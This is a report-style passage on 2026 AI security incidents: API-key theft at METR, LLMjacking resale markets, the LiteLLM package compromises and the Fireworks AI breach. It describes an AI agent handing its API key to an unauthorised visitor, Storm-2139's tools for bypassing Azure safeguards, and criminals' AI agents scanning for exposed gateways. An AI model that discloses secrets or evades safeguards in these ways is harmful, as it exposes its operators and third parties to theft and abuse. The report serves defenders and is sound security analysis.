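The researcher ran AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The dashboard for controlling them was deliberately placed on the public internet, behind a Google login. The server also held an API key for METR's general account, which gave access to publicly available models. The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from plain-language instructions. Its login check had a fail-open flaw, so when the check broke, it admitted everybody without any warning. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

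METR suspects the attacker found the dashboard by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent disclosed it. The attacker then used the stolen key over the following three weeks, and added a login credential to the server to get back in later.

This attack barely counts as prompt injection. With the login check off, the application treated any visitor as an authorised user, so the attacker did not need to hide instructions in a document or override anyone else's. The agent's access to the key mattered more. In the dental booking firm's setup, code on the server attaches the key to each request and the model never receives it. An agent that can run commands on a server, however, can usually read the files and settings stored there, including the key through which its usage is billed. David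 C's advice to give a model no more privileges than the person whose text it handles would have helped here, but the researcher presumably built the dashboard assuming that no outsider would ever type into it.

### Three weeks without an alarm

The theft cost roughly $29,000 a day at list prices, and METR gives three reasons for not noticing.

METR staff often run evaluations that use huge numbers of tokens, the small chunks of text that providers count to measure and bill usage. Tests of unreleased models also produce many error messages about exceeding usage limits. These are often spurious, and staff had become used to them. METR's internal dashboard did not show every user when requests were hitting those limits. The model's developer had given METR free credits, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key.

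The first reason is similar to Target's missed alerts, and it applies most to an organisation that runs large experiments. An eight-person firm with a steady few hundred patients a day would more easily recognise a sudden jump in usage, if anyone looked. The third reason could apply to any start-up that relies on a provider's free credits, since nobody there would get a bill large enough to ask about.

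METR eventually realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It cut off the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR says it alerted the AI company itself, whereas in the Vercel case, if Zagoruiko's report is right, OpenAI alerted its customer.

The developer bore most of the direct cost. That cost was presumably below $600,000, because list prices include a margin over the cost of running the models. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, started monitoring for unusual key use and introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online. It also clarified its rules about keeping METR credentials on personal machines.

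### What the stolen key could not open

METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive, and the keys it holds fall into two of them.

| Category | Data | API keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts already public | None listed |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include reasoning the developer hides from customers | Keys to unreleased models, to hidden reasoning, or to models without production safeguards |
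| Highly sensitive information | Confidential information such as model architectures, training processes and release dates | None listed |

METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers and tries to make the first two easy to work with. The researcher whose server leaked the key had no access to the sensitive categories. The thief therefore got access to models that any paying customer could use.

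Losing a key from the third category, which gives access to models without production safeguards, would have been far more serious. Developers turn off protections such as refusals or classifiers on these models so that evaluators can measure what the models can do. Nobody can buy such access. A thief who had it might have gotten help with a cyberattack that the public version of the same model would refuse.

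The stolen key came from an area where METR had accepted lighter controls, and the damage stayed there. Target's network apparently lacked that kind of separation. Separation also takes little effort compared with the other precautions METR has since taken. It requires only a decision about which people and machines get which keys, and nobody has to watch for alerts at night. Most small deployers have nothing like a third-category key, but many have, or could have, separate keys for experiments and the live product.

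### The campaign in May

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money, and METR thinks they may have wanted access to frontier models, the most capable ones available or in development. They relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. They tried passwords on METR's login services, tried to get OAuth tokens, scanned services soon after METR put them online and sent phishing messages to staff.

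By coincidence, METR had just introduced a vulnerability in its public website for viewing evaluation transcripts. The site included an endpoint, an address that accepts requests from other programs, that let visitors query a database. Queries returned only public data by default, but a bug allowed access to unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain nothing more sensitive than the second category, but some third-category material had ended up in it by accident.

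An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the endpoint offline and paid a reward. The attackers had also probed the endpoint in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any private data, and thinks it highly unlikely that they could have found and downloaded the sensitive transcripts without causing any error messages. METR had taken the endpoint down at the start of the campaign and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, but the attackers did not return to it.

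The transcripts would have shown what unreleased models had written but would not have let anyone run those models. Still, the mistake shows a limit of METR's categories. Information barriers work only if staff and software put each item on the correct side, and here sensitive outputs ended up on the wrong side.

There is little evidence about the attackers' motive. METR doesn't identify them or the source of the tip, and says only that the attackers "may have been" looking for frontier access. If they were, the 1,000-firm calculation applies less to them than to the March attacker, because a thief who wants an unreleased model has to get into its developer or one of the few organisations with early access, such as METR.

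METR responded to the tip by shutting down nearly all its public services, along with internal access to sensitive data, while it investigated. A research organisation can do that for a while, but it would be much harder for a firm that runs appointment books for 200 dental practices.

### From a stolen key to a subscription

METR does not say what the March attacker did with the models. In other cases, investigators have traced stolen access to people who sell it.

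*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, 2 November 2026) draws on several thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during the year. One set of criminals breaks into companies, and another runs what the report calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers.

*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the thieves most often started with a stolen cloud credential, such as a live login session or a key belonging to a piece of software. A cloud credential can be worth more than a model key, because an intruder with enough permissions can create new model keys or turn on new services. In several incidents, the victims had never used the AI service they were billed for. According to *LLMjacking*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), the attackers switched on Amazon's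 Bedrock or Google's Gemini API in the victim's account and ran up charges within minutes or hours.

Attackers can get some model keys without a break-in. One group collected companies' keys from public code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Another, which Google tracks as UNC6993, ran a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users and persuaded visitors to paste in data containing a live access token. The token worked without a password or second factor, for the same reason that Context.ai's tokens did.

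Infostealers also supply the market. Google reported in September, according to IT Brief's summary, that some of them now look for the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which may contain API keys in plain text. For *Inside the underground market for AI access*, the login company Okta searched one batch of stolen data for AI providers' keys and login sessions. The batch came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of sessions that were still valid. The sellers had given it away on the messaging service Telegram as a free sample to attract subscribers.

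The group that searched GitHub checked whether a key worked by sending requests for a single token of output. The victim's detection tools did not flag them. Such a request costs almost nothing, so an alert for unusual spending would miss it too, and a small firm would have little chance of noticing the theft before heavy use begins.

The reseller then adds the key to a pool used by a mixer, a gateway that accepts a subscriber's request, forwards it with one of the pooled keys and records the usage. To the provider, the request looks like one from the victim whose key was used. If a victim revokes a key, the mixer can switch to another.

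Jet Night, the report's main example, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it advertises as the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Markovic. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls with a victim's stolen keys in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. Jet Night has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims found the thefts and revoked their keys.

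In another case, the attacker registered a web address that looked like it belonged to one of the victim's internal machines and used it to route the victim's model access to a reseller called newapi.pro. The reseller's customers used up the victim's quotas.

### What the victim loses and the reseller earns

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google and Mandiant as having seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. These are the worst cases, and press coverage of the report gives no average.

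The Jet Night figures work out to more than 17 calls a second. If the whole bill came from those 500,000 calls, each cost about $2. That is high for a chatbot's reply but plausible for a request from an agent that sends long documents or a lot of code with every step.

At $60 a month, a reseller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. Jet Night's number of subscribers is unknown, but its income from those eight hours was probably a small fraction of the victim's loss. The business can still be profitable because the reseller does not pay for the tokens. This is also why Jet Night can offer unlimited use at a flat rate. An honest reseller would lose money on every heavy user, but heavy use only makes Jet Night's keys stop working sooner.

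Keys eventually stop working, so resellers constantly need new ones. According to the Google report that IT Brief summarised, average marketplace prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026, which suggests that demand is growing faster than supply.

The crime predates these reports, and the cloud-security company Sysdig described the first documented attacks in mid-2024, coining the word LLMjacking. In July of that year it recorded over 85,000 requests to Bedrock in one day, and it estimated that thieves using the most expensive models could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, as CyberInsider reported. That figure was hypothetical in 2024, but by 2026 Mandiant was seeing such bills.

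### Transfer stations

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same trade from the buyers' side in August 2026. It calls the resellers "transfer stations". Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, where customers anonymously buy credits that work with several providers' models. Demand comes from high prices and from providers' regional restrictions, which prevent some customers from buying access directly.

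Many transfer stations run on one of two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, both legitimate tools for spreading requests across several keys. In some cases, Unit 42 traced many malicious requests to addresses hosting new-api. Attackers had taken credentials exposed by accident and connected them to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Neither Unit 42 nor Google names its victims, so their million-dollar cases could overlap.

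Unit 42 also describes how a thief with a senior developer's account, rather than a single key, can create more keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts and logs. A spending cap therefore protects much better against a leaked key than against an intruder who can change the cap.

Sources disagree about how much of the trade depends on stolen keys. Google infers from Jet Night's low price that it could make a profit only with stolen keys. But an investigation by Matt Lenhard, summarised by the developer Simon Willison (2026), found that resellers get their discounts mainly in other ways. They abuse free trials and pass requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and sometimes pay with stolen credit cards or reverse the payment afterwards. A low price alone is therefore weak evidence of key theft. The case against Jet Night is stronger because of the outages and because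 investigators saw a supplier giving it stolen keys.

Lenhard's findings also matter to small deployers because the booking firm could supply this market without losing its key. If its chatbot answers any question a visitor types, a reseller can pass customers' programming questions through it, and the firm pays for the answers.

Resellers may also cheat their customers. Unit 42 warns that a transfer station can send requests to a cheaper model than the one advertised, or search customers' prompts for sensitive data. A developer who uses one to save money may expose source code containing passwords, which could then be used in another theft.

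### Storm-2139: a provider sues

Microsoft had already traced one of these operations and taken it to court. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to produce illicit content through its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*.

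Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into three roles. Creators wrote tools to bypass the service's safeguards, providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels, and users made the images. Microsoft's amended complaint mentions sexual images of celebrities made without their consent, other sexually explicit content and images depicting misogyny. Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them.

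Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let it seize a website that the group depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January, members began blaming one another, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to accuse fellow members. In one message, an anonymous informant with an unknown motive alleged that a single reselling service had over 3,500 users.

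In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records the seizure but no final judgment.

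The lawsuit shows that a provider can respond to stolen keys in ways its customers cannot. A firm that finds an unexpected charge can revoke the key, but it sees only its own account. Microsoft could connect misuse across many customers' accounts and had the money to pursue people in four countries. Even so, it did not name the defendants until seven months after it discovered the abuse.

Microsoft describes the seizure's effect on Storm-2139 as a powerful deterrent. The members' quarrels do suggest that it disrupted the group. There is little sign that it deterred anyone else, since Google and Unit 42 found a larger trade, organised in much the same way, a year and a half later. Part of the reason may be that a Virginia court's ruling is hard to enforce against a defendant in Iran.

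### Who buys, and what they do with it

Many buyers seem to be doing ordinary work. Unit 42 says that transfer stations' customers are in many cases developers looking for cheap access. These buyers harm the account holder and undermine providers' rules about where their models may be used, but a programmer who uses someone else's key to get help with a website does not obviously endanger anyone else.

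Criminals also use stolen access because it hides them. The security company Intezer explains in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* that providers look for abuse and close the accounts responsible, and that a payment method leaves a trail for investigators. When the key is stolen, the trail leads only to the victim, and the victim's account is the one banned. An AI specialist at the security company eSentire says that many hacking crews who buy AI accounts simply want the tools.

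Unit 42 raises a third possibility, that states could use transfer stations to train their own models on the answers of better ones, at a fraction of the usual cost. The method would work, but Unit 42 doesn't describe any state doing this.

The Storm-2139 case provides the best evidence that stolen keys cause harm beyond the customer's bill. Microsoft linked stolen customer keys to a particular group and to abusive images of real people, who had no connection to the customers that lost the keys. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case, but they are specific, and the company had access to the records of its own service.

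The evidence for cyberattacks is weaker. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who argues that securing model access would protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Sugue also reports that some thieves used the stolen access for their own operations, but does not describe what those operations did.

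One incident shows what Hultquist may have in mind. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an intruder broke into an organisation's cloud systems, set up a team of AI agents and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents worked around technical problems on their own. But the intruder built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a kind of tool anybody can subscribe to, so while the case is good evidence that agents make thieves faster, it doesn't show that this thief needed a stolen model key.

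In most of these cases, the thief could have opened an account to use the same public model, with the same refusals and classifiers. A stolen key lets them use it for free and under someone else's name. Neither advantage is worth much to a fraudster sending a few hundred messages. But a bill of $100,000 a day would usually make it pointless to run agents day and night against thousands of targets, and a stolen key removes that bill. Hultquist's warning is therefore plausible, but so far the public evidence for it is mostly reasoning about costs, with few documented attacks.

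### Victims that were not small

Mandiant's cases fit poorly with the idea that small deployers are the weak link. Google describes the victims as enterprises in financial services, retail, technology and transportation. It does not give their sizes, but they could hire one of the best-known incident-response firms, and a thief could spend $100,000 in a day through some of their accounts.

Both facts also make the sample unrepresentative. A firm of eight people that loses $4,000 to a reseller is more likely to revoke the key and argue with the provider than to call Mandiant, so thefts from small firms could be far more common than the reports suggest. The reports show that having security staff is not enough to prevent key theft, but they cannot show whether large or small firms lose keys more often.

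Large firms may be better targets. They have more developers, and so more keys and more places to leak them, and heavy legitimate use can hide a thief's requests, as it did at METR. A small customer's account may also have a low usage limit, though Unit 42 says that many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can use and bill for them later. Where there is no limit, a key from the booking firm could be worth as much to a reseller as one from a bank.

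The victims who had never turned on an AI service fit the picture even less well, because they were not deploying any model until an intruder used one at their expense. Their weakness was an exposed cloud credential, which a firm of any size can have, and care in choosing or configuring an AI product would not have protected them.

The victim's size matters more after the theft. A bank can absorb a $1 million bill and has lawyers to dispute it. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money from AI services and that the cost could bankrupt smaller businesses, although it names none that has failed this way.

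## LiteLLM, 2026: a compromised software package

Resellers of stolen keys need a steady supply because they keep losing the ones they have, and a gateway is a good place to find more. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that many firms run on their own servers. In March and October 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the machines where people installed them.

The dental booking firm might use a gateway like LiteLLM to run conversations on one provider's model and keep another's as a backup. LiteLLM lets the firm's code call more than 100 models in a single format. It keeps the providers' keys in a database and can give each application its own internal key with a budget, which limits the damage if a programmer leaks an internal key. But the gateway needs the providers' keys in readable form to forward requests, so an intruder who controls it can get them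 all at once. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, calls the providers' keys the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. A gateway may also hold cloud permissions and connections to internal systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

Attackers can break into gateways one at a time, or they can tamper with the software that thousands of them run.

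### A key that nobody revoked

Two days after the October attack, the company that maintains LiteLLM, also called LiteLLM, published its own account. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal tool that ran AI agents. The company quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, which strangers might already have copied.

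The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the tool and took an OAuth token. The agents needed a token to submit code changes on GitHub, and LiteLLM had given them one with unrestricted permissions from the account that owned all its repositories. GitHub normally requires a second factor from an owner before sensitive changes, but it did not require one for changes made with this kind of token. The stolen tokens in the Vercel case similarly bypassed login checks.

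The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's build system, the machines that automatically test and package its software, to steal the secrets stored there. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of two of these jobs within minutes. The stolen secrets included the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges, as well as credentials for several other internal systems. The attacker searched those systems mainly for more keys to AI models.

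LiteLLM had moved its releases to a separate repository after the March compromise, and at first this helped. On 21 October the attacker proposed a change there that would make the release system fetch malicious code, but could not get the required approvals. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions.

To publish a release, the attacker would normally still have needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But that same week, the company had relaxed the rule so that it could publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang notes that someone with the owner's token could have removed the device rule anyway, which is probably right. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route.

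### Two hours online

The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California) on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers install most shared Python software. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack 26 minutes later. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. LiteLLM also distributes container images, which bundle the program with everything it needs to run. The infected images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

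Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. The attacker must therefore have stolen credentials from at least some real machines, although no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

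Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit "tens of thousands of users", but the download count does not show that. The count averages almost eight downloads a second, which suggests that most were automated. A build system may reinstall the package every time a programmer changes the code, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. Security companies also download new releases to inspect them. The count could also miss victims, because it covers the PyPI package but not the container images, and because a firm can copy one download onto many servers.

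### Why the malware ran in other programs

Malicious code in a package usually runs only when a program uses that package, but the code in this release ran whenever Python started. At startup, Python checks certain files among the installed packages and can execute instructions in them, a feature that lets packages set themselves up. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the release used such files for both its credential stealer and a backdoor. Any Python program on the machine would therefore trigger both, even one that had nothing to do with AI. The owner might not even know LiteLLM was there, because installing one package often installs others that it depends on.

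Besides the gateway's own keys, the malware collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, the tokens of AI coding tools and the secrets of build systems, according to Cornelißen. If a programmer at the booking firm had installed LiteLLM on a laptop just to try it, the firm could have lost the password to its patient database, even if it had never run a gateway.

### The March compromise and TeamPCP

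In March, a criminal group called TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through Trivy, another company's open-source tool that scans software for known flaws. TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. LiteLLM had referred to the scanner by a tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of fixing the exact version. According to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, the altered scanner stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On 24 March, TeamPCP used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

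Callum McMahon of the research company FutureSearch reported the malicious versions (advisory reproduced by Openwall, 2026), and PyPI quarantined the package within a few hours. The first version ran its malware only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The second ran it whenever Python started, as the October release did.

The number of victims is again uncertain. In August the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock put it at more than 2,500 organisations, including Cisco, Samsung and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, says more cautiously that the releases "may have" exposed these organisations' credentials. A credential for a large company's systems could also have come from a contractor's computer.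 With such large companies on the list, it is hard to argue that only careless small firms were caught, although large companies are also the most likely to make the news.

CloudSEK counted 434,000 affected build pipelines, or roughly 170 for each organisation. If October's downloads were spread the same way, 49,000 of them would represent fewer than 300 organisations. There is no reason to expect the same ratio, but the calculation shows how far the number of downloads can exceed the number of organisations.

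Some of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months later. The researcher Kevin Beaumont tested several that the affected organisation insisted it had replaced, and found them still valid. LiteLLM's mistake with its master key was evidently common.

The breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with training data, probably came through the March release. Mercor linked the breach to the LiteLLM compromise. It had some interest in blaming a supplier, but it was also in the best position to know the cause. Data from the breach later reportedly helped outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted.

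Trend Micro concluded that TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM as part of a wider campaign against developers' tools and was not specifically targeting AI systems. The October attacker, by contrast, searched for model keys from early on. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

### Agents that search for exposed gateways

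A thief can get in through a LiteLLM gateway that a firm has left open, without compromising the package. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported on a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. The scan doesn't show who owned the gateways, so some may be large companies' forgotten experiments.

Intruders do not always notice when a hacked server gives them access to AI models. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) describes a compromised server named "LiteLLM-Proxy", connected to Amazon's Bedrock models, which the security company Darktrace caught mining cryptocurrency in June. This was ordinary computing that the intruder could have done on any hacked server.

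Other attackers target gateway keys deliberately. On 13 November Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, reported that criminals had been using AI agents to search for exposed gateways and collect the keys inside. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

Amazon learned this from its decoy servers, some of which posed as servers offering an AI model between 3 October and 5 November. The criminals' agents used these decoys as their underlying model. An agent sends its instructions and earlier results with every request, so Amazon received both.

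Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) gives the fullest summary. The agents looked for LiteLLM and similar programs through internet scanning services, public code and other sources. They tried default passwords, management pages without a login and known software flaws, then tested the keys they found and pooled the working ones. They graded each find, from a lead to a key with a spendable balance. Amazon says the operation used stolen keys to run the models behind further searches, so it could partly fund itself. The targets included One API and New API, the programs on which many transfer stations run, so some of the victims may themselves have been thieves.

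The decoys provide unusually direct evidence of what the agents attempted, but weaker evidence of what they achieved. The notes described work against "hundreds of targets", but some of those targets may not have been compromised, and an agent can record a success that did not happen. The decoys could only detect operators whose agents connected to them, so a criminal who paid for a model in the normal way would not appear in the data.

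Evidence from real victims shows that AI agents do break into organisations, but not how often they get in through gateways. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) links one campaign, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. In one successful break-in, the attacker used stolen code-repository credentials and then took secrets from the build system, much as LiteLLM's attacker had. McCarthy and Ramati also warn that ARTEX has hundreds of modified copies and many unrelated users, so Amazon's findings should not be read as part of a single campaign.

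### What a small firm could have done

The easiest protection against the October release was to pin the package, which means setting one exact version to install until someone changes it. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, explains that the attack affected people who installed LiteLLM unpinned from PyPI during those two hours. A firm that had pinned the previous version, 1.106.2, would have continued to get it.

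Container images need more care, because the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to infected images for over two hours. A firm using "main-stable" might reasonably have thought it was the cautious choice. Checking that a package was genuine would not have helped either. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the March release passed the standard integrity checks because TeamPCP had published it with real credentials. In October, LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version.

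A firm that pins its software versions still has to update eventually, and it could do so while a malicious release is available. A rule against installing releases less than a few days old would have avoided both compromises, since each malicious release was gone within hours. But the rule also delays urgent fixes. Shriki found a login flaw in LiteLLM that attackers could exploit on hundreds of internet-facing gateways, whose owners would not want to wait a week for the fix. For a small firm, a delay of a few days with exceptions for fixes to serious flaws seems best, especially if its gateway is not on the public internet.

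Replacing keys after an infection was much harder in time. The attacker was testing stolen credentials by around nine in the morning in California, less than three hours after PyPI quarantined the release. A firm there would have had to read the news on arriving at work, find out whether any machine had installed the package, and replace every secret that machine could reach. The Korean post also advises deleting the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, so updating alone was not enough.

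The security researcher hrbrmstr planted decoy Amazon credentials on a server and saw a thief try them on Bedrock within ten seconds of taking them (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026). Nobody can replace a key that fast, but rotation is still worthwhile because most of the cost comes from the hours or weeks of use that follow the first test. Setting a low spending limit on each provider key in advance protects a firm until it replaces the stolen key, but not if the thief has a cloud credential that can turn on new services.

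The firm can defend against searching agents more easily than against a malicious release. It can put the gateway on a private network, or at least require a login on every page and change the default master key. These steps don't require a security team, but someone has to know that the gateway exists.

Only PyPI or LiteLLM could remove the malicious package for everyone. PyPI acted 77 minutes after Machluf's report, so if downloads came at a steady rate, about three-quarters of them happened after someone had warned about the package. Only LiteLLM could have revoked its master key, given its agents a narrower token or kept the device rule in place. Customers could not have checked, before installing the update, whether LiteLLM had done any of this.

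## Fireworks AI, 2026: a breach at a company that runs models for others

A firm that wants to use an open-weight model without maintaining a server can pay an inference host to run it. (Inference means running a trained model to get answers.) Fireworks AI is one of the most widely used hosts. Intruders broke into it twice in October 2026, and three of its customers, Uber, Notion and Cursor, then had to warn their own users.

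Fireworks was young but well funded. Bordeaux's profile for Contrary Research put it at 304 employees and $1.8 billion in funding in August 2026. It had more than 10,000 customers, and investors had valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. It would have counted as a large business in the UK government's survey.

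### What an inference host holds

If the dental booking firm moved its model to a host, the host would receive every prompt, including the patient's record, and would also have the firm's billing details. A host does not have to keep prompts after answering them, and Fireworks' main inference service keeps none by default.

Customers who do more than send prompts leave more with the host. They may upload datasets to train a model or have one process thousands of documents in a batch. They may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and leave the resulting private weights with the host. They may also store API keys there. For example, a customer running an evaluation job, which tests a model on a set of tasks, might need a key to another provider's model that grades the answers.

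Some customers also give the host a credential for their own cloud storage so it can fetch their data. The data never has to move to the host, but anyone who steals the host's credential can read it. Uber and Cursor both lost data this way.

### The two break-ins

On 6 October, Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had read settings used in customers' evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens they had stored as secrets. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

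A month later, in an update on 9 November, Fireworks reported that the intrusion had also affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The intruder did not get payment card numbers because Fireworks does not store them.

The update also described a second break-in, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and "run an unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

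The most detailed summary of the update, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), is in Chinese. According to this summary, Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened, has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, and found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service. Fireworks also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets for batch jobs and training, so even customers whose data was safe lost some of the service.

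Fireworks blames a financially motivated LLMjacking group, but it is less clear whether that group was behind both break-ins. Bloomberg reported that the evidence concerned the early October incident and that Fireworks had not said who carried out the later one. However, the update refers to "the unauthorized third party" when describing the second break-in, which suggests Fireworks thinks it was the same intruder.

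Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder first got its internal credentials. This seriously limits what others can learn from the case, because the cause could be anything from a sophisticated attack to a leaked key like the one that let the attacker into LiteLLM.

### What "incomplete models" could mean

Stolen weights would be harder to deal with than stolen keys, because a provider can revoke a key but cannot disable a thief's copy of a model. Fireworks' phrase "incomplete models" could mean models still in training or sets of files with some parts missing. 杨 translates it as unfinished model weights, while David writes "incomplete model weights", which could mean either.

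A copy with large parts missing may be useless. But developers regularly save a model partway through training, and a version saved late in training usually runs and can be nearly as good as the finished one. The published accounts do not identify the models or their owners, or make clear whether the intruder copied whole files.

Even if the intruder took working models, there is no sign that they included a leading developer's closed model. Fireworks sells access mainly to open-weight models, and a customer's private model there would typically be an adapted version of one. The intruder would gain whatever the customer's training had added, which could be commercially valuable and might reveal some of the training data. For general purposes, such as writing malicious code, the intruder could probably have downloaded a similar model for free.

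I therefore count this as probable access to private weights, with little evidence that it increased the danger to outsiders. It still matters for weight security, because the same break-in at a host holding a stronger, closed model could have had much worse results.

### Uber: drivers' licences

On 7 October, the intruder used Fireworks' credentials to read Uber data stored in the cloud, including names, addresses, dates of birth, licence numbers and images of drivers' licences. Uber reported in filings that 149,346 people across the United States were affected, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

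Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials and started containing it on 6 October. It notified Uber on 9 October, two days after the theft, and Uber immediately cut its data connections. That three-day gap was short compared with the Vercel and Salesloft cases. A warning on the 6th might have prevented the theft, but only if Fireworks already suspected that the intruder had credentials for Uber's data.

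Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to this environment. Because the intruder used the vendor's genuine credentials, "no alerts were triggered", according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). Uber therefore had no warning, unlike Target, which had ignored its alarms. Detecting an intruder with valid credentials requires alerts for unusual behaviour, such as a login from a new place or a sudden bulk download.

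### Notion: chat transcripts

Notion, which makes an online workspace for notes and documents, ran open-weight models on Fireworks for its own product. It also had Fireworks classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use Notion's AI. The intruder got transcripts used for Insights, affecting fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

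Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second break-in. At that point it had identified only synthetic test data. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning, and the day after that it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruder might have accessed customer data too, and it confirmed the full dataset two days later. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November.

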